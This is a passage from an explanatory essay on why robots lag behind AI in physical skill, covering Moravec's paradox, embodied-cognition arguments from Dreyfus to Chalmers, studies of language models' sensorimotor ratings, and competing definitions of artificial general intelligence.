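r = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

With all 100 tasks, the top of the fraction is 625 − 625, so the correlation is zero and a task's difficulty for people doesn't predict its difficulty for machines. If researchers drop the tasks in cells *a* and *d*, the fraction becomes −625 / 625, or −1, and every remaining task that is hard for people is easy for machines. The result is still misleading if they keep five of the 25 tasks in each of those cells, because the correlation is then −0.67.

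The even split is an assumption, and nobody knows the real proportions. The argument shows that a list of striking examples can't establish a general rule, but it doesn't refute the examples. Human operators far outperformed the best model on RoboDojo's real tasks, and adding other tasks to the sample, such as tic-tac-toe, wouldn't change that result.

Within a single field, the evidence points away from the paradox. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that software tasks that take people longer are harder for AI. On its main set of tasks, each doubling of the time a person needs multiplied the AI's odds of failure by about 1.8. The paradox, if it holds at all, applies to comparisons between fields, such as programming and plumbing.

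A fair test across fields would need a broad list of tasks that AI researchers hadn't chosen. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (Schaal, 2025) used such a list, with more than 19,000 tasks from the US Labor Department's catalogue of occupations. Three language models rated the tasks on four factors from Erdil's essay, including how much people's performance varies and how much data exists. Management and science ranked as the most open to automation, and construction and maintenance were among the least. Because the ratings use Erdil's factors and no machine attempted the tasks, the ranking shows what Erdil's theory implies for the labour market but can't confirm the theory.

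### Vision and mathematics as test cases

Narayanan's best counterexample is computer vision. Recognizing objects was once a standard illustration of the paradox, since animals have done it for hundreds of millions of years. Around 2012, deep learning on graphics chips brought a sudden leap in performance. Most of the scientific ideas behind that leap dated from the 1980s, before Moravec's book appeared.

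The episode counts against using the paradox to predict that a skill will stay hard for machines. It is less damaging to the evolutionary account, which implies only that machines should acquire evolutionarily older skills later than newer ones. Machines did learn chess long before they could reliably recognize a cat. The episode even supports Moravec's argument about computing power, because Narayanan himself attributes the delay to a lack of fast enough chips.

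Narayanan also disputes the other half of the paradox, that reasoning is easy for machines. He argues that early reasoning programs worked only in closed settings with complete rules, such as chess, and that the problem of building AI to replace human expertise in open-ended fields like law or scientific research was "still very much unsolved".

The results of 2026 have made that claim out of date for mathematical research. OpenAI's agents settled the Navier–Stokes problem in September. In August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) had reported that Claude tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about a function closely tied to the prime numbers. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the hypothesis, found with Claude and written in about 17 million lines of the proof-checking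 language Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day.

Alpöge had guided Claude through months of work, so this proof alone wouldn't show that a model can do research without an expert. But Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that Konstantin Kakaes of Quanta Magazine contrasted it with 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt.

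These successes fit well with another of Narayanan's suggestions, that reasoning may be limited by a lack of verifiers, meaning ways to get quick and accurate feedback. A chess program can play millions of games and learn who won each one, but nothing can grade millions of legal arguments that way. In mathematics, as in law, nobody can list the useful ideas in advance, but a computer can check the result, as it can in chess. The proofs are therefore poor evidence about how well AI will do in law.

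Even in mathematics, some of the work has no automatic check. In *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Collas (2026) argues that theorems and proofs are only the residue of mathematics and that its real product is human understanding. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed that all 175,187 files of Alpöge's proof compile, but his readable guide, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), still rests on thirteen statements that it doesn't prove. People can come to understand an AI proof later, however. Human experts have already unpacked one of the related quasi-Riemann hypothesis, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

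### What would close the lag

The proposed causes overlap, but they differ in what they imply engineers should do:

| Explanation | What should close the lag | Fit with the robot results |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution | Learning methods as good as the brain's | Mixed |
| Introspection | Learning from examples instead of written rules | Good for walking, poor for handling objects |
| Data | More recordings, and more varied ones | Good |
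| Feedback | Cheap attempts that software can score | Good |
| Cost of failure | Settings in which mistakes do no harm | Poor for skill, better for deployment |

If the age of a skill determined how hard it is for robots, locomotion should be harder than handling tools, because animals walked long before any of them had hands. In 1998 Moravec pictured human abilities as a landscape that computers were slowly flooding, with theorem proving in the foothills and locomotion and hand-eye coordination among the highest peaks. The foothills have flooded, as he expected, but robots now outrun people and still struggle with laundry. Robots also learned to walk well on four legs before they did on two, even though four-legged walking is ancient, so a defender of the evolutionary account can't easily explain the mismatch by pointing out that running on two legs is fairly recent.

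The introspection account fits some advances in automation, but it doesn't explain why robot hands remain unreliable. If the problem was that people can't describe their own skills, machines that learn from examples should avoid it. Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* cites a 2013 forecast, since disproved by learning from data, that automation would depend on programmers planning for every contingency. Figure's balance network likewise replaced hand-written code. But today's robot hands also learn from examples, so something else must be holding them back.

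Danger and breakage can't be the main reason for low success rates. Failures in a simulator do no damage, yet in July 2026 even the best model failed at RoboDojo's simulated tasks far more often than human operators did. These risks matter more for deployment, since they determine how reliable a robot has to be before anyone will buy it. They also discourage people from training real robots by trial and error, which is part of the feedback problem.

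Robots have repeatedly improved with more training data, as expected if a shortage of data explains the lag. Pretraining on human video made Figure's robots far more successful in unfamiliar homes, and π0.5 improved as its training covered more homes.

The availability of feedback explains some cases that the amount of data doesn't. Erdil considered a shortage of good data the only roadblock to automating mathematical research, and AI overcame it in under two years. Walking robots had few recordings to learn from, but a simulator can detect a fall at once and start again. METR makes the same point about benchmarks, which are nearly always cheap to run and score and therefore easy to improve on through reinforcement learning. Conversation, by contrast, has an enormous amount of text to learn from but no exact way to score a reply.

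Machines thus seem to have made rapid progress where they had either plentiful data or accurate feedback that was easy to get. Robots handling objects in homes have had neither, because recordings are scarce, simulators model friction inaccurately, and a person has to reset the room after each attempt. This pattern rests on a handful of cases, and the mathematical models also learned from a great deal of text. If the pattern holds, a simulator that modelled contact accurately should quickly improve handling, even without many new recordings.

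Neither explanation fully fits HexaShell's results. GPT-6 Astra did well on RoboDojo's simulated tasks without any robot demonstrations, so general knowledge and time to reason can replace much of the missing robot data. But they did not stop objects from slipping out of the gripper, and a sense of touch might help more with that.

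## Arguments that general intelligence requires a body

Some philosophers and roboticists think a system without a body can't be generally intelligent, however many theorems it proves. They see this as a deeper problem than the limits of touch sensors, recordings and simulators, which engineers can improve. Their views are part of **embodied cognition**, a research programme based on the idea that thinking depends on having and using a body. People in this field defend several claims, and sometimes use evidence for one to support another.

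### Three theses

The **acquisition thesis** is that a system needs a body to become intelligent. A child learns what "heavy" means by lifting things, and if this thesis is right, reading about weights is no substitute. The **constitution thesis** is that the body is part of the intelligence, so thinking happens in a system of brain, body and perhaps surroundings. The **content thesis** is that the content of a creature's concepts depends on the kind of body it has. A creature without hands or a mouth might recognize cups, but it wouldn't have quite the human concept of a cup.

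An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embodied Cognition* helps show the difference between acquisition and constitution. A hot oven makes a scone rise but is not part of the scone, while baking powder makes it rise and is also an ingredient. On the acquisition thesis, the body is like the oven, a cause of intelligence but not part of it, whereas on the constitution thesis it is like the baking powder and is part of intelligence itself.

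The philosopher Lawrence Shapiro divides the field into three themes. Two of them, "constitution" and "conceptualization", match the constitution and content theses. The third, "replacement", is the claim that scientists should stop explaining thought as computation on internal representations. The acquisition thesis is not one of Shapiro's themes, and a conventional cognitive scientist could accept it.

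If only the acquisition thesis is true, a model trained in a robot could still be intelligent after a developer copied its weights to a server. If the constitution thesis is true, that copy would not be intelligent. If only the content thesis is true, a language model could be intelligent, but its concepts would differ somewhat from ours.

### Dreyfus: skill without rules

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at Berkeley, published *What Computers Can't Do* in 1972, when most AI programs applied written rules to lists of facts. In *Mind over Machine* (1986), he and his brother Stuart described how people learn to drive. A beginner follows a rule, such as changing gear at ten miles an hour, while an expert changes gear when the engine sounds and feels right, without consulting any rule. Dreyfus called this direct response to a situation "skilled coping."

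The brothers also had a chess master, Julio Kaplan, play at five seconds a move while adding up numbers read to him at about one per second. He still more than held his own against a slightly weaker master, which suggests that he wasn't working out his moves step by step.

Dreyfus's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Skilled behaviour doesn't come from following rules.
2. Rules couldn't produce it, because each rule needs another rule to determine when it applies, and so on without end.
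3. People escape this regress because their bodily skills and needs make the relevant features of a situation stand out.
4. Computers have only rules and facts.
5. Computers therefore can't be generally intelligent.

Step 4 is no longer true, because a neural network learns from examples without anyone writing rules for what is relevant. Dreyfus recognized this in a 1992 edition of his book, but argued that a network would generalize as people do only if it had needs, emotions and a body like theirs. This argument is closer to the content thesis. Language models are evidence against it, since they usually pick out what matters in a written request without such a body. They can probably do this because what people write depends partly on what they find relevant.

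In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2024), the philosopher David Chalmers adds that researchers have found it surprisingly easy to adapt text-trained models to control bodies. RT-2 is an example, but its movements still came from robot recordings, which limits this reply. Dreyfus's distinction between knowing facts and knowing how to do something still describes robots well, but it doesn't follow that a system without bodily know-how lacks general intelligence.

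### Brooks: robots without a map

Rodney Brooks, who later argued that robots can't learn dexterity from video, claimed in *Intelligence Without Representation* (1991) that language and reasoning must be fairly simple once a creature can move about and react to its surroundings. He inferred this from evolution, since life took about three billion years to produce insects, while writing is only about 5,000 years old.

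His other premise was that human intelligence is too complex and too little understood for researchers to divide it into the right parts. He concluded that they should build complete "Creatures" that work in the real world, then add abilities one at a time. When he built Creatures this way, he found that internal models of the world were a hindrance.

Shakey, a robot from the late 1960s, built a symbolic model of its room and planned each move from it, and some of its tasks took days. Brooks's robot Allen had sensors connected directly to three behaviours: avoiding obstacles, wandering at random and heading for a chosen target. The behaviours could override one another, and together they produced flexible movement without a map, an approach Brooks described as letting a robot "use the world as its own model".

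A robot can do without internal representations only when dealing with things it can currently sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists tasks that seem to need representations, such as thinking about unicorns, or working out a route from B to C after learning only the routes from A to B and from A to C. Even a kitchen robot needs a representation of the sink to find it again after turning away.

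AI also developed in the opposite order, with language models learning to write and reason before anyone had built a robot as agile as a mouse. Researchers therefore didn't have to begin with simple creatures. Brooks could answer that these models learned from text written by people who had bodies. In that case, the models needed people with bodies to learn from, but didn't need bodies of their own.

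In *Intelligence without Robots*, a reply to Brooks, Oren Etzioni argued that robots are neither necessary nor sufficient for AI research. He proposed building agents for operating systems and databases instead, partly because software experiments are cheaper. Today's computer-use agents are much like the ones he proposed.

### Is the body part of the mind?

Brooks's robots moved in response to their sensors, and each movement changed what the sensors detected next. Some defenders of the constitution thesis argue that when brain, body and surroundings continuously affect each other, they form one thinking system. The philosopher Andy Clark applies this to writing. A writer puts down half-formed thoughts, reads them and revises them, so Clark considers the paper part of the thinking.

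Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa object that a close causal connection doesn't make one thing part of another. A bowling ball's spin depends on its contact with the lane, but the lane isn't spinning. Clark's defenders answer that a part of a thinking system doesn't have to think by itself, and that a single neuron, for example, doesn't.

Clark and Chalmers also argue that if a forgetful man uses his notebook just as other people use their memories, the notebook is part of his memory. This assumes that what matters is the role something plays, not what it is made of. But then, Shapiro points out, the details of a body shouldn't matter either. A computer could play the same role, so this defence of the constitution thesis gives no reason to think that intelligence needs flesh or limbs.

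### Harnad's dictionary

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), Stevan Harnad asked how a computer's symbols could mean anything to the computer itself. Suppose someone who knows no Chinese tries to learn it from a dictionary that defines Chinese words only in Chinese. Every definition leads to more unknown characters. Harnad argued that a program whose symbols connect only to other symbols is in the same position. He called the meaning of its output "parasitic" on the people who interpret it, as *An Essay concerning machine understanding* (2024) explains.

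Harnad thought the problem could be solved. According to *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023), he proposed grounding a basic set of symbols in sensory representations, then using language to combine those symbols into the rest. Some of these representations would resemble what the senses receive, and others would capture the features that identify a category. In Harnad's example, someone who can already recognize horses and stripes can learn "zebra" from the description "a horse with stripes".

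*The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out that Harnad raised the symbol grounding problem against symbolic AI, and that he hoped to solve it by combining symbols with neural networks. Today's multimodal assistants, with their image encoders, look much like that combination. If that is enough for grounding, a system needs visual input but doesn't need a body.

Harnad is not persuaded that ChatGPT has solved the symbol grounding problem. He argues in *Language writ large* (2025) that such models completely lack sensorimotor grounding, and that regularities in human language at very large scale may explain why they do so well without it. His description fits a text-only model better than one that can point to a cup in a photograph.

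### Bender and Koller's octopus

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied a similar argument to language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They imagined two people, A and B, stranded on separate islands and exchanging messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it learns which replies usually follow which messages. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

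Small talk goes well. Then a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus can't help, because it has never encountered a bear or a stick and doesn't know what the words refer to.

Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between words and what a speaker intends to communicate, which usually concerns something outside language. Because a language model's training data contains only the words, they conclude that the model can't learn meaning from it, and that a sufficiently sensitive test would expose the failure.

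In their 2020 paper "Climbing towards NLU", Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave GPT-2, a text-only model from 2019, a plea for help from someone being chased by a bear. Its replies were useless. It also failed to complete "three plus five equals", and they argued that such problems were beyond any pure language model. GPT-3, which appeared the same year, could already add two-digit numbers.

The octopus in Bender and Koller's thought experiment learned only from two people's chat, whereas a language model also learns from survival manuals, physics textbooks and accounts of bear attacks. Bender and Koller could still maintain that a model which gives good advice on surviving a bear attack doesn't understand that advice. But then giving good advice no longer shows understanding, and their argument rests entirely on the definition of meaning.

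### LeCun and the four-year-old's eyes

Yann LeCun's comparison of a four-year-old's eyes with a language model's text turns the complaint about text into arithmetic. When he assumes that the optic nerves carry 2 megabytes a second, the two totals come out about equal. In a 2024 version, he assumed 20 megabytes a second and a model trained on 10 trillion tokens of two bytes each, which put the child far ahead:

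(16,000 × 3,600 × 20,000,000) / (10¹³ × 2) ≈ 58

The ratio therefore depends heavily on rough guesses, but the child receives as much data in four years as a person could read in many thousands of years. LeCun concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

Counting bytes is a poor way to measure what a child learns, because what the child sees changes little from one moment to the next. LeCun answers that this repetition is useful, since a network can learn only from data that is partly predictable.

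Children who are blind from birth are harder for LeCun to explain, because they receive none of this visual data and still grow up intelligent. Touch and hearing supply some of what they need, but much less data. If each of the roughly 17,000 touch receptors in each hand carried one byte a second, both hands would supply about 2 × 10¹² bytes in four years, less than 2% of LeCun's lower total for the eyes.

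Blind people also know a good deal about colour. A 2021 study by Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and colleagues found that adults blind from birth agreed less than sighted adults about the colours of particular objects. But they reasoned about colour in much the same way, judging for example that two stop signs would probably be the same colour and two cars might not be. People can evidently learn from language how colour works in the world, though perhaps not what red looks like.

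LeCun's argument supports training on video more than it supports giving AI a body. Better evidence for the acquisition thesis comes from an experiment with kittens that Richard Held and Alan Hein published in 1963. They raised the kittens in darkness except for a few hours a day on a small carousel. One kitten of each pair walked and pulled the other around in a basket, so both had nearly the same visual experience. Only the kittens that walked learned to judge depth and place their paws, although the passengers recovered after a few days of moving freely. Seeing is therefore not enough for a kitten to learn visually guided movement. The experiment doesn't show that language or mathematics depends on movement in the same way.

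### Thinking without senses or movement

Chalmers rejects the assumption, behind the arguments about grounding, that thinking requires some sensory contact with the world. He imagines a "pure thinker" that has never had senses or even mental images, but proves that there are infinitely many prime numbers. This doesn't seem contradictory, and he argues that we should accept it as possible unless someone finds a hidden link between all thought and sensing. There is good evidence that people's concept of red draws on vision, but much weaker evidence that their concept of two does.

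Chalmers accepts that a pure thinker, which can think but has no senses, couldn't fully grasp "red", "painful" or "loud", and probably not "dancing". If it could also read and write, it could learn about Barack Obama or water from other people's words, much as we learn about most historical figures. He concludes that a lack of senses restricts what a system can think about but doesn't prevent it from thinking. He leaves open whether language models think, and calls his arguments "far from conclusive".

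The argument is about what is possible, and being able to imagine something is weak evidence that anyone could build it. Chalmers himself thinks that a human born with no working senses would very probably never learn to think, so the acquisition thesis may be true of people even if it is false of machines. AI's mathematical proofs are more direct evidence that a system can reason without a body, at least in mathematics, which Chalmers expects pure thinkers to be able to do.

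People with severe paralysis show that much thought can survive without movement. Jean-Dominique Bauby, a French editor left almost completely paralysed by a stroke, dictated *The Diving Bell and the Butterfly* by blinking one eye. A defender of the acquisition thesis will reply that Bauby had already spent decades walking and handling things. Chalmers allows for such cases in his version of the sensory claim, which says that thinking requires *having had* the capacity to sense.

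Children who have never moved normally are a better test. The more severe forms of spinal muscular atrophy weaken the muscles from infancy, so many affected children never walk. Alexander von Gontard and colleagues reported in 2002 that children and adolescents with the condition had normal intelligence. A child therefore does not need ordinary movement to become intelligent.

But these children have working senses and some movement, and other people can move them and bring them objects. They also have living bodies that get hungry, tired and hurt. No known person has lacked all of this, so studying paralysis or blindness can't establish whether intelligence depends on any of it.

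### Asking language models about flowers

Psychologists have tested the content thesis. In one experiment, people pressed a button to say whether sentences such as "open the drawer" made sense. They answered faster when reaching the button meant moving their hand in the same direction as the action described. Other studies found that reading "kick" activates brain areas that control the legs. But Bradford Mahon and Alfonso Caramazza suggest that the word's meaning may bring leg movements to mind without including them.

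Language models allow another test, because they have learned words without a human body. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared human ratings of about 4,442 English words with ratings from four 2023 models. Seven questions, such as how exciting or pleasant a word is, did not mention particular senses or movements. Six concerned the senses, such as how much people experience a flower by smelling it, and five concerned movement, such as how much they experience it through actions of the torso. The models' first replies stated that they had no body, so the researchers asked how *human beings* experience each thing.

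They then checked whether a model agreed with individual people as closely as people agreed with each other:

| Model | Trained on images | General features matched (of 7) | Senses matched (of 6) | Kinds of movement matched (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Yes | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Yes | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | No | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM 2 | No | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Across the four models, the totals are 16 of 28 comparisons for general features, 4 of 24 for the senses and 2 of 20 for movement.

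Training on images seemed to help. The study's preprint, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), gives correlations between the models' ratings and average human ratings, where 1 means the model ranked the words in exactly the same order as people did. For how strongly people experience things by sight, the correlation was 0.27 for GPT-3.5 and 0.76 for GPT-4. For actions of the feet and legs, it rose less, from 0.38 to 0.58. In general, GPT-4 improved most on the features that people link most closely with vision. But GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in many other ways, and Gemini matched people on none of the senses despite its image training, so images can't be the whole explanation.

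Newer models do better when asked to give ratings. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) tested 21 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The best model's ratings of 751 nouns on 14 features, from colour to morality, had an average correlation of 0.76 with people's ratings, against an estimated ceiling of 0.87 for agreement between groups of people. Larger models did better.

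The results were very different when the models had to list whatever came to mind for abstract words such as "justice". The researchers sorted the answers into categories and compared how often each category came up for each word. The best correlation with people was 0.38, against a ceiling of about 0.97, and larger models did no better. The models gave more word associations than people did, and fewer emotions and inner states. They also resembled each other more than people. Training the models to be assistants explains part of the gap, since versions without that training were moderately closer to people.

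Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, tried to close the gap between GPT-4o-mini's ratings and people's by training the model on human ratings. Before this training, its vision ratings had a correlation of −0.08 with people's, even though the model can process images. Afterwards, correlations were above 0.8 for seven of the eleven senses and kinds of movement. Training on Dutch ratings also improved the model's English ratings. Training it on questions and answers about the same features barely improved its ratings.

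A model can thus learn to describe bodily experience much as people do without having any. This makes ratings a weak test of whether concepts require a body, because a good score may show only that the model knows how people answer. A bad score is also hard to interpret, since someone who can't say how much the torso contributes to experiencing a flower may still know what a flower is. The listing results are better evidence for a modest content thesis. They suggest that people and models connect the same words with different things, though they don't show that the models' concepts are worse for reasoning.

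### What would count as a body?

If intelligence requires a body, developers need to know whether a simulated body, a robot arm or a computer desktop would be enough. For the acquisition thesis, the kitten experiment suggests that a learner has to act and observe the results. An agent can do this with any of the three, but it learns different things from each. On a desktop, it can learn how menus respond to clicks, but not how a wet glass slips. With a simulated body, it can practise handling glasses, but how realistic the practice is depends on how accurately the simulator models friction. With a robot arm, it encounters real friction but gets far less practice. A desktop may be enough if the thesis is about learning to act and correct mistakes, but a robot arm is the safest choice if it is about understanding the physical world.

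The implications of the constitution thesis depend on why the body is supposed to matter. If a continuous loop of action and feedback is enough, a desktop qualifies, since each click changes the screen and the screen affects the next click. The form of the loop may matter little. When Aggarwal and Welleck replaced the screen, mouse and keyboard with text commands in their four navigation and vision tasks, scores changed by no more than four points, and the screen version scored higher on two of them.

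Another school, autopoietic enactivism, holds that thinking grows out of the way living things, even bacteria, maintain themselves. A desktop, a simulation and a robot arm all fail to meet this condition, and so would a humanoid robot that could do every household chore. Progress in robotics therefore can't settle whether this view is true.

On the content thesis, each of these bodies would shape an AI's concepts differently. A robot with a two-fingered gripper would have a concept of grasping that leaves out much of what a hand can do. An AI with a simulated human body might come closer to human concepts, but it would still need something like thirst for "cup" to mean exactly what it means to a person. An AI without that concept would think differently from us, but this would make it less general only if general intelligence has to be human.

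## Does weak physical skill show that AI generality is narrow?

Even without a theory about bodies, a sceptic can doubt that AI is general because robots fail at tasks such as making beds. But the best-known attacks on the idea of general intelligence started from other arguments, and two of them appeared before any of today's robot models existed.

### Kelly, Chollet and LeCun

In 2017 Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, published "The Myth of a Superhuman AI". *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply from Princeton's technology policy centre (CITP), restates his main claims. Kelly argued that intelligence has many dimensions, so the phrase "smarter than humans" is meaningless. He also argued that people don't have general-purpose minds and that AIs won't either.

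The same year, François Chollet, who later designed the first of the ARC tests, wrote an essay arguing against an intelligence explosion, in which AI would rapidly improve itself far beyond human ability. Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* quotes Chollet's summary that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". Chollet saw the brain as one part of a system that includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture. He thought the environment currently limits human intelligence more than the brain does.

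Yann LeCun said on a podcast in late 2025 that people are highly specialised and only seem general to themselves, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He said people are terrible at chess, for instance, because they can't hold enough possible moves in memory. He also cited Moravec's paradox, pointing out that computers mastered calculus decades ago but robots still can't do what any cat can.

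Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree. He called a system general if its architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and he said that brains and today's large AI models both roughly meet that definition. He also found it amazing that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747.

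Hassabis's theoretical standard is too easy to meet. With unlimited time and memory, an old laptop could run any learning program, yet nobody would call it generally intelligent. LeCun and his co-authors make a similar point in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), answering that people, with finite memory, time and attention, can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. Hassabis himself said in January 2026 that AI systems were "nowhere near" human level, according to Fortune (2026).

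Kelly, Chollet and LeCun all deny that *people* are general. Someone who cites clumsy robots usually means instead that AI is narrower than people. There are at least three ways to argue for a conclusion like this from the physical lag, and refuting each would take different evidence.

### Failing at too much of what people do

The simplest argument is a matter of counting:

1. A general intelligence can do nearly everything that people can do.
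2. Much of what people do is physical.
3. AI fails at most physical tasks unless developers have prepared it for them.
4. Therefore AI is not general.

Step 3 was clearly true in mid-2026, when human operators far outperformed every model on RoboDojo's real robots. It is becoming less certain because scores on the simulated version rose steeply over the following months.

Step 1 is more doubtful, because the result depends on which tasks go on the list. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a list has 60 non-physical tasks and 40 physical ones, and an AI matches people on 57 of the non-physical tasks and 4 of the physical ones. It then matches people on 95% of the non-physical tasks but only 61% of the whole list.

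No one person can do everything on such a list either. A surgeon may be unable to weld, but could probably learn. Some definitions are therefore based on what a system can learn, and robots are behind here too. GEN-1.5 learned short tasks from five minutes of demonstrations, but Robot.com records up to 50 hours per task before its humanoid starts work, and still expects to need remote operators.

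A robot could refute the argument by matching ordinary adults, in places it had never been, at a long list of physical tasks chosen by someone other than its developer. It would have to use one set of weights for all the tasks, since models on Table30 did much worse without a separate version for each task. This result would make step 3 false, so the argument would fail under any definition of "general".

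### Every mind as a specialist

Goldfeder and colleagues start from the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no learning method does best on every problem. A small example shows why universal ability is impossible. A picture made of 300 black or white dots can take 2³⁰⁰ forms, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Storing a completely arbitrary rule for sorting these pictures into two groups takes one bit per picture. No brain or computer could do this, because it requires far more bits than there are atoms in the observable universe.

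Nobody needs rules that give similar pictures unrelated answers, though. Most useful rules, such as the one that separates cups from bowls, give similar pictures the same answer. The fact that no system can learn every possible rule is therefore little evidence about whether one system can handle cups, legal contracts and calculus.

On this view, we would expect AI to lag in physical skill, because evolution prepared people to move about and handle things, while training on text prepared language models for language. But if this makes AI a specialist, people are specialists too, so it gives no reason to call AI narrower.

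Goldfeder and colleagues make a prediction that researchers can test with robots. They expect an AI that folds both proteins and laundry to be worse at folding proteins than a specialist, unless it has specialised parts. The results so far are mixed. SIMA 2's score on a mathematics test fell by 15% when it learned to play games. But π0.7 matched specialist robot models at their own tasks, and practice at other games made Game-TARS better at Minecraft. More results like the last two, especially from a model that also excelled at science, would count against the prediction.

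However, the exception for specialised parts makes Goldfeder and colleagues' claim hard to refute. Some large models already send each input to a few of many sub-networks, and Kelly sees this design as similar to his own view, according to Every's *How to Predict the Future Like Kevin Kelly*. If one of these models predicted protein structures and folded laundry better than any specialist, Goldfeder and colleagues could still call it a team of specialists, even though its owner would have a single system that did both jobs.

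One mind can also be better than another even if intelligence has many dimensions. Princeton CITP compares intelligence to playing centre field in baseball, which takes running, throwing and hitting. A professional does all three better than an amateur, so "better" has a clear meaning. *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* quotes LeCun as expecting machines to surpass people in every domain where people are intelligent. His objection is largely to the word "general", and gives little reason to expect AI to stay narrow.

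### Methods that can't reach physical skill

LeCun's more substantial objection to current methods is that "tokenizing the world" will not produce human-level AI, because the real world is too complicated. Goldfeder and colleagues add that models that generate output piece by piece accumulate errors, so a long output is very unlikely to be entirely correct.

This argument uses the same calculation as the one for a chore with many steps and has the same weakness, which is that it assumes nobody corrects mistakes. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis has about 17 million lines. Even if each line had a one-in-a-million chance of containing a permanent error, the chance of a flawless proof would be about 1 in 24 million. The proof exists because software can flag a bad line and Claude can rewrite it. A robot can retry a missed grasp but can't undo dropping a glass, so the calculation describes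 robots better than it describes mathematics.

Whether LeCun is right also depends on how broadly the method is defined. Training on text alone won't teach a robot to move, but few developers rely on text alone. They add recordings of movement, and some train their models to predict video. Defined broadly, the method is to train large networks on ever more data, and robots have so far kept improving with it. If that method can't produce physical skill, success rates should level off well below those of people even as data and models grow many times larger. Nobody has shown such a plateau for robots in general, though the existing trends also stop well short of human reliability.

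Brooks points out in *Parallels between Generative AI and Humanoid Robots* that the data for language models already existed, whereas companies have to pay people to produce data for humanoids. If the money ran out, robots would stop improving even if the method was sound. If LeCun turned out to be right about the method, engineers could still attach a different kind of controller to a language model, and the combined system might be general even though neither part was.

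### Definitions with and without physical work

Much of the disagreement stems from different definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, count only non-physical tasks. They write that physical ability makes a system more general but is not a prerequisite for AGI. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, ask whether an AI matches a well-educated adult in ten mental abilities. They leave out motor skills and touch to measure the mind rather than "the quality of its actuators or sensors".

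Google DeepMind's newer framework does include movement. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) lists ten faculties and places control of a body or robot under "generation", together with writing, speech and computer use. It doesn't yet cover touch in detail. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as autonomous systems that outperform people "at most economically valuable work", but doesn't specify whether that includes manual work. The psychologist Gary Marcus has proposed five tests for AGI, one of which is to work as a competent cook in any kitchen.

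These definitions give different answers about an AI that is excellent at everything else but has no physical skill:

| Definition | Could this AI qualify? |
|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Yes |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Yes |
| Burnell and colleagues | Depends on how the abilities within a faculty are combined |
| OpenAI's charter | Only if most valuable work is non-physical |
| Marcus's five tests | No |

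For the charter, let *s* be the share of economic value that comes from physical work, and *c* the share of the remaining work at which the AI outperforms people. The AI qualifies if

(1 − s) · c > 0.5

If physical work makes up 40% of the value, an AI without physical skill has to outperform people at more than 83% of the rest. If physical work makes up half or more, such an AI can't qualify. Morris and colleagues doubt that OpenAI meant to include robotics, because the company closed its robotics division in 2021. But OpenAI wrote the charter three years before that, so the closure is weak evidence of what the charter meant.

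Under Burnell and colleagues' framework, an AI that lags behind people in even one faculty does not match the generality of human intelligence. But excellent writing and computer use could raise an AI's overall score for "generation" enough to hide its poor motor control. Hendrycks and colleagues weight their ten abilities equally. If they added motor skill as an eleventh, an AI that was perfect at the other ten could fall from 100% to as low as 91%. It would still look nearly complete but no longer count as AGI, which requires 100%.

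"Narrow" describes such an AI poorly under any of these definitions. Morris and colleagues use the word for systems with a clearly limited task or set of tasks, such as a chess program. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a proposal by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel to replace the choice between "narrow" and "general" with five levels. An agent at the fourth level can work in most domains of human cognitive tasks, and one at the fifth can do all of them. A scale like this lets people describe AI as very broad but not as broad as a person.

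### Does leaving out physical work make generality too easy?

In a 2026 comment in *Nature*, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at the University of California San Diego argued that language models are generally intelligent by reasonable standards. Johnson, writing for the university, says they looked for breadth across domains and strong performance within them. They judged that leading models already met two of their three tiers of evidence, conversation and expert work. The highest tier, revolutionary scientific discovery, looks much closer after AI's mathematical results later that year.

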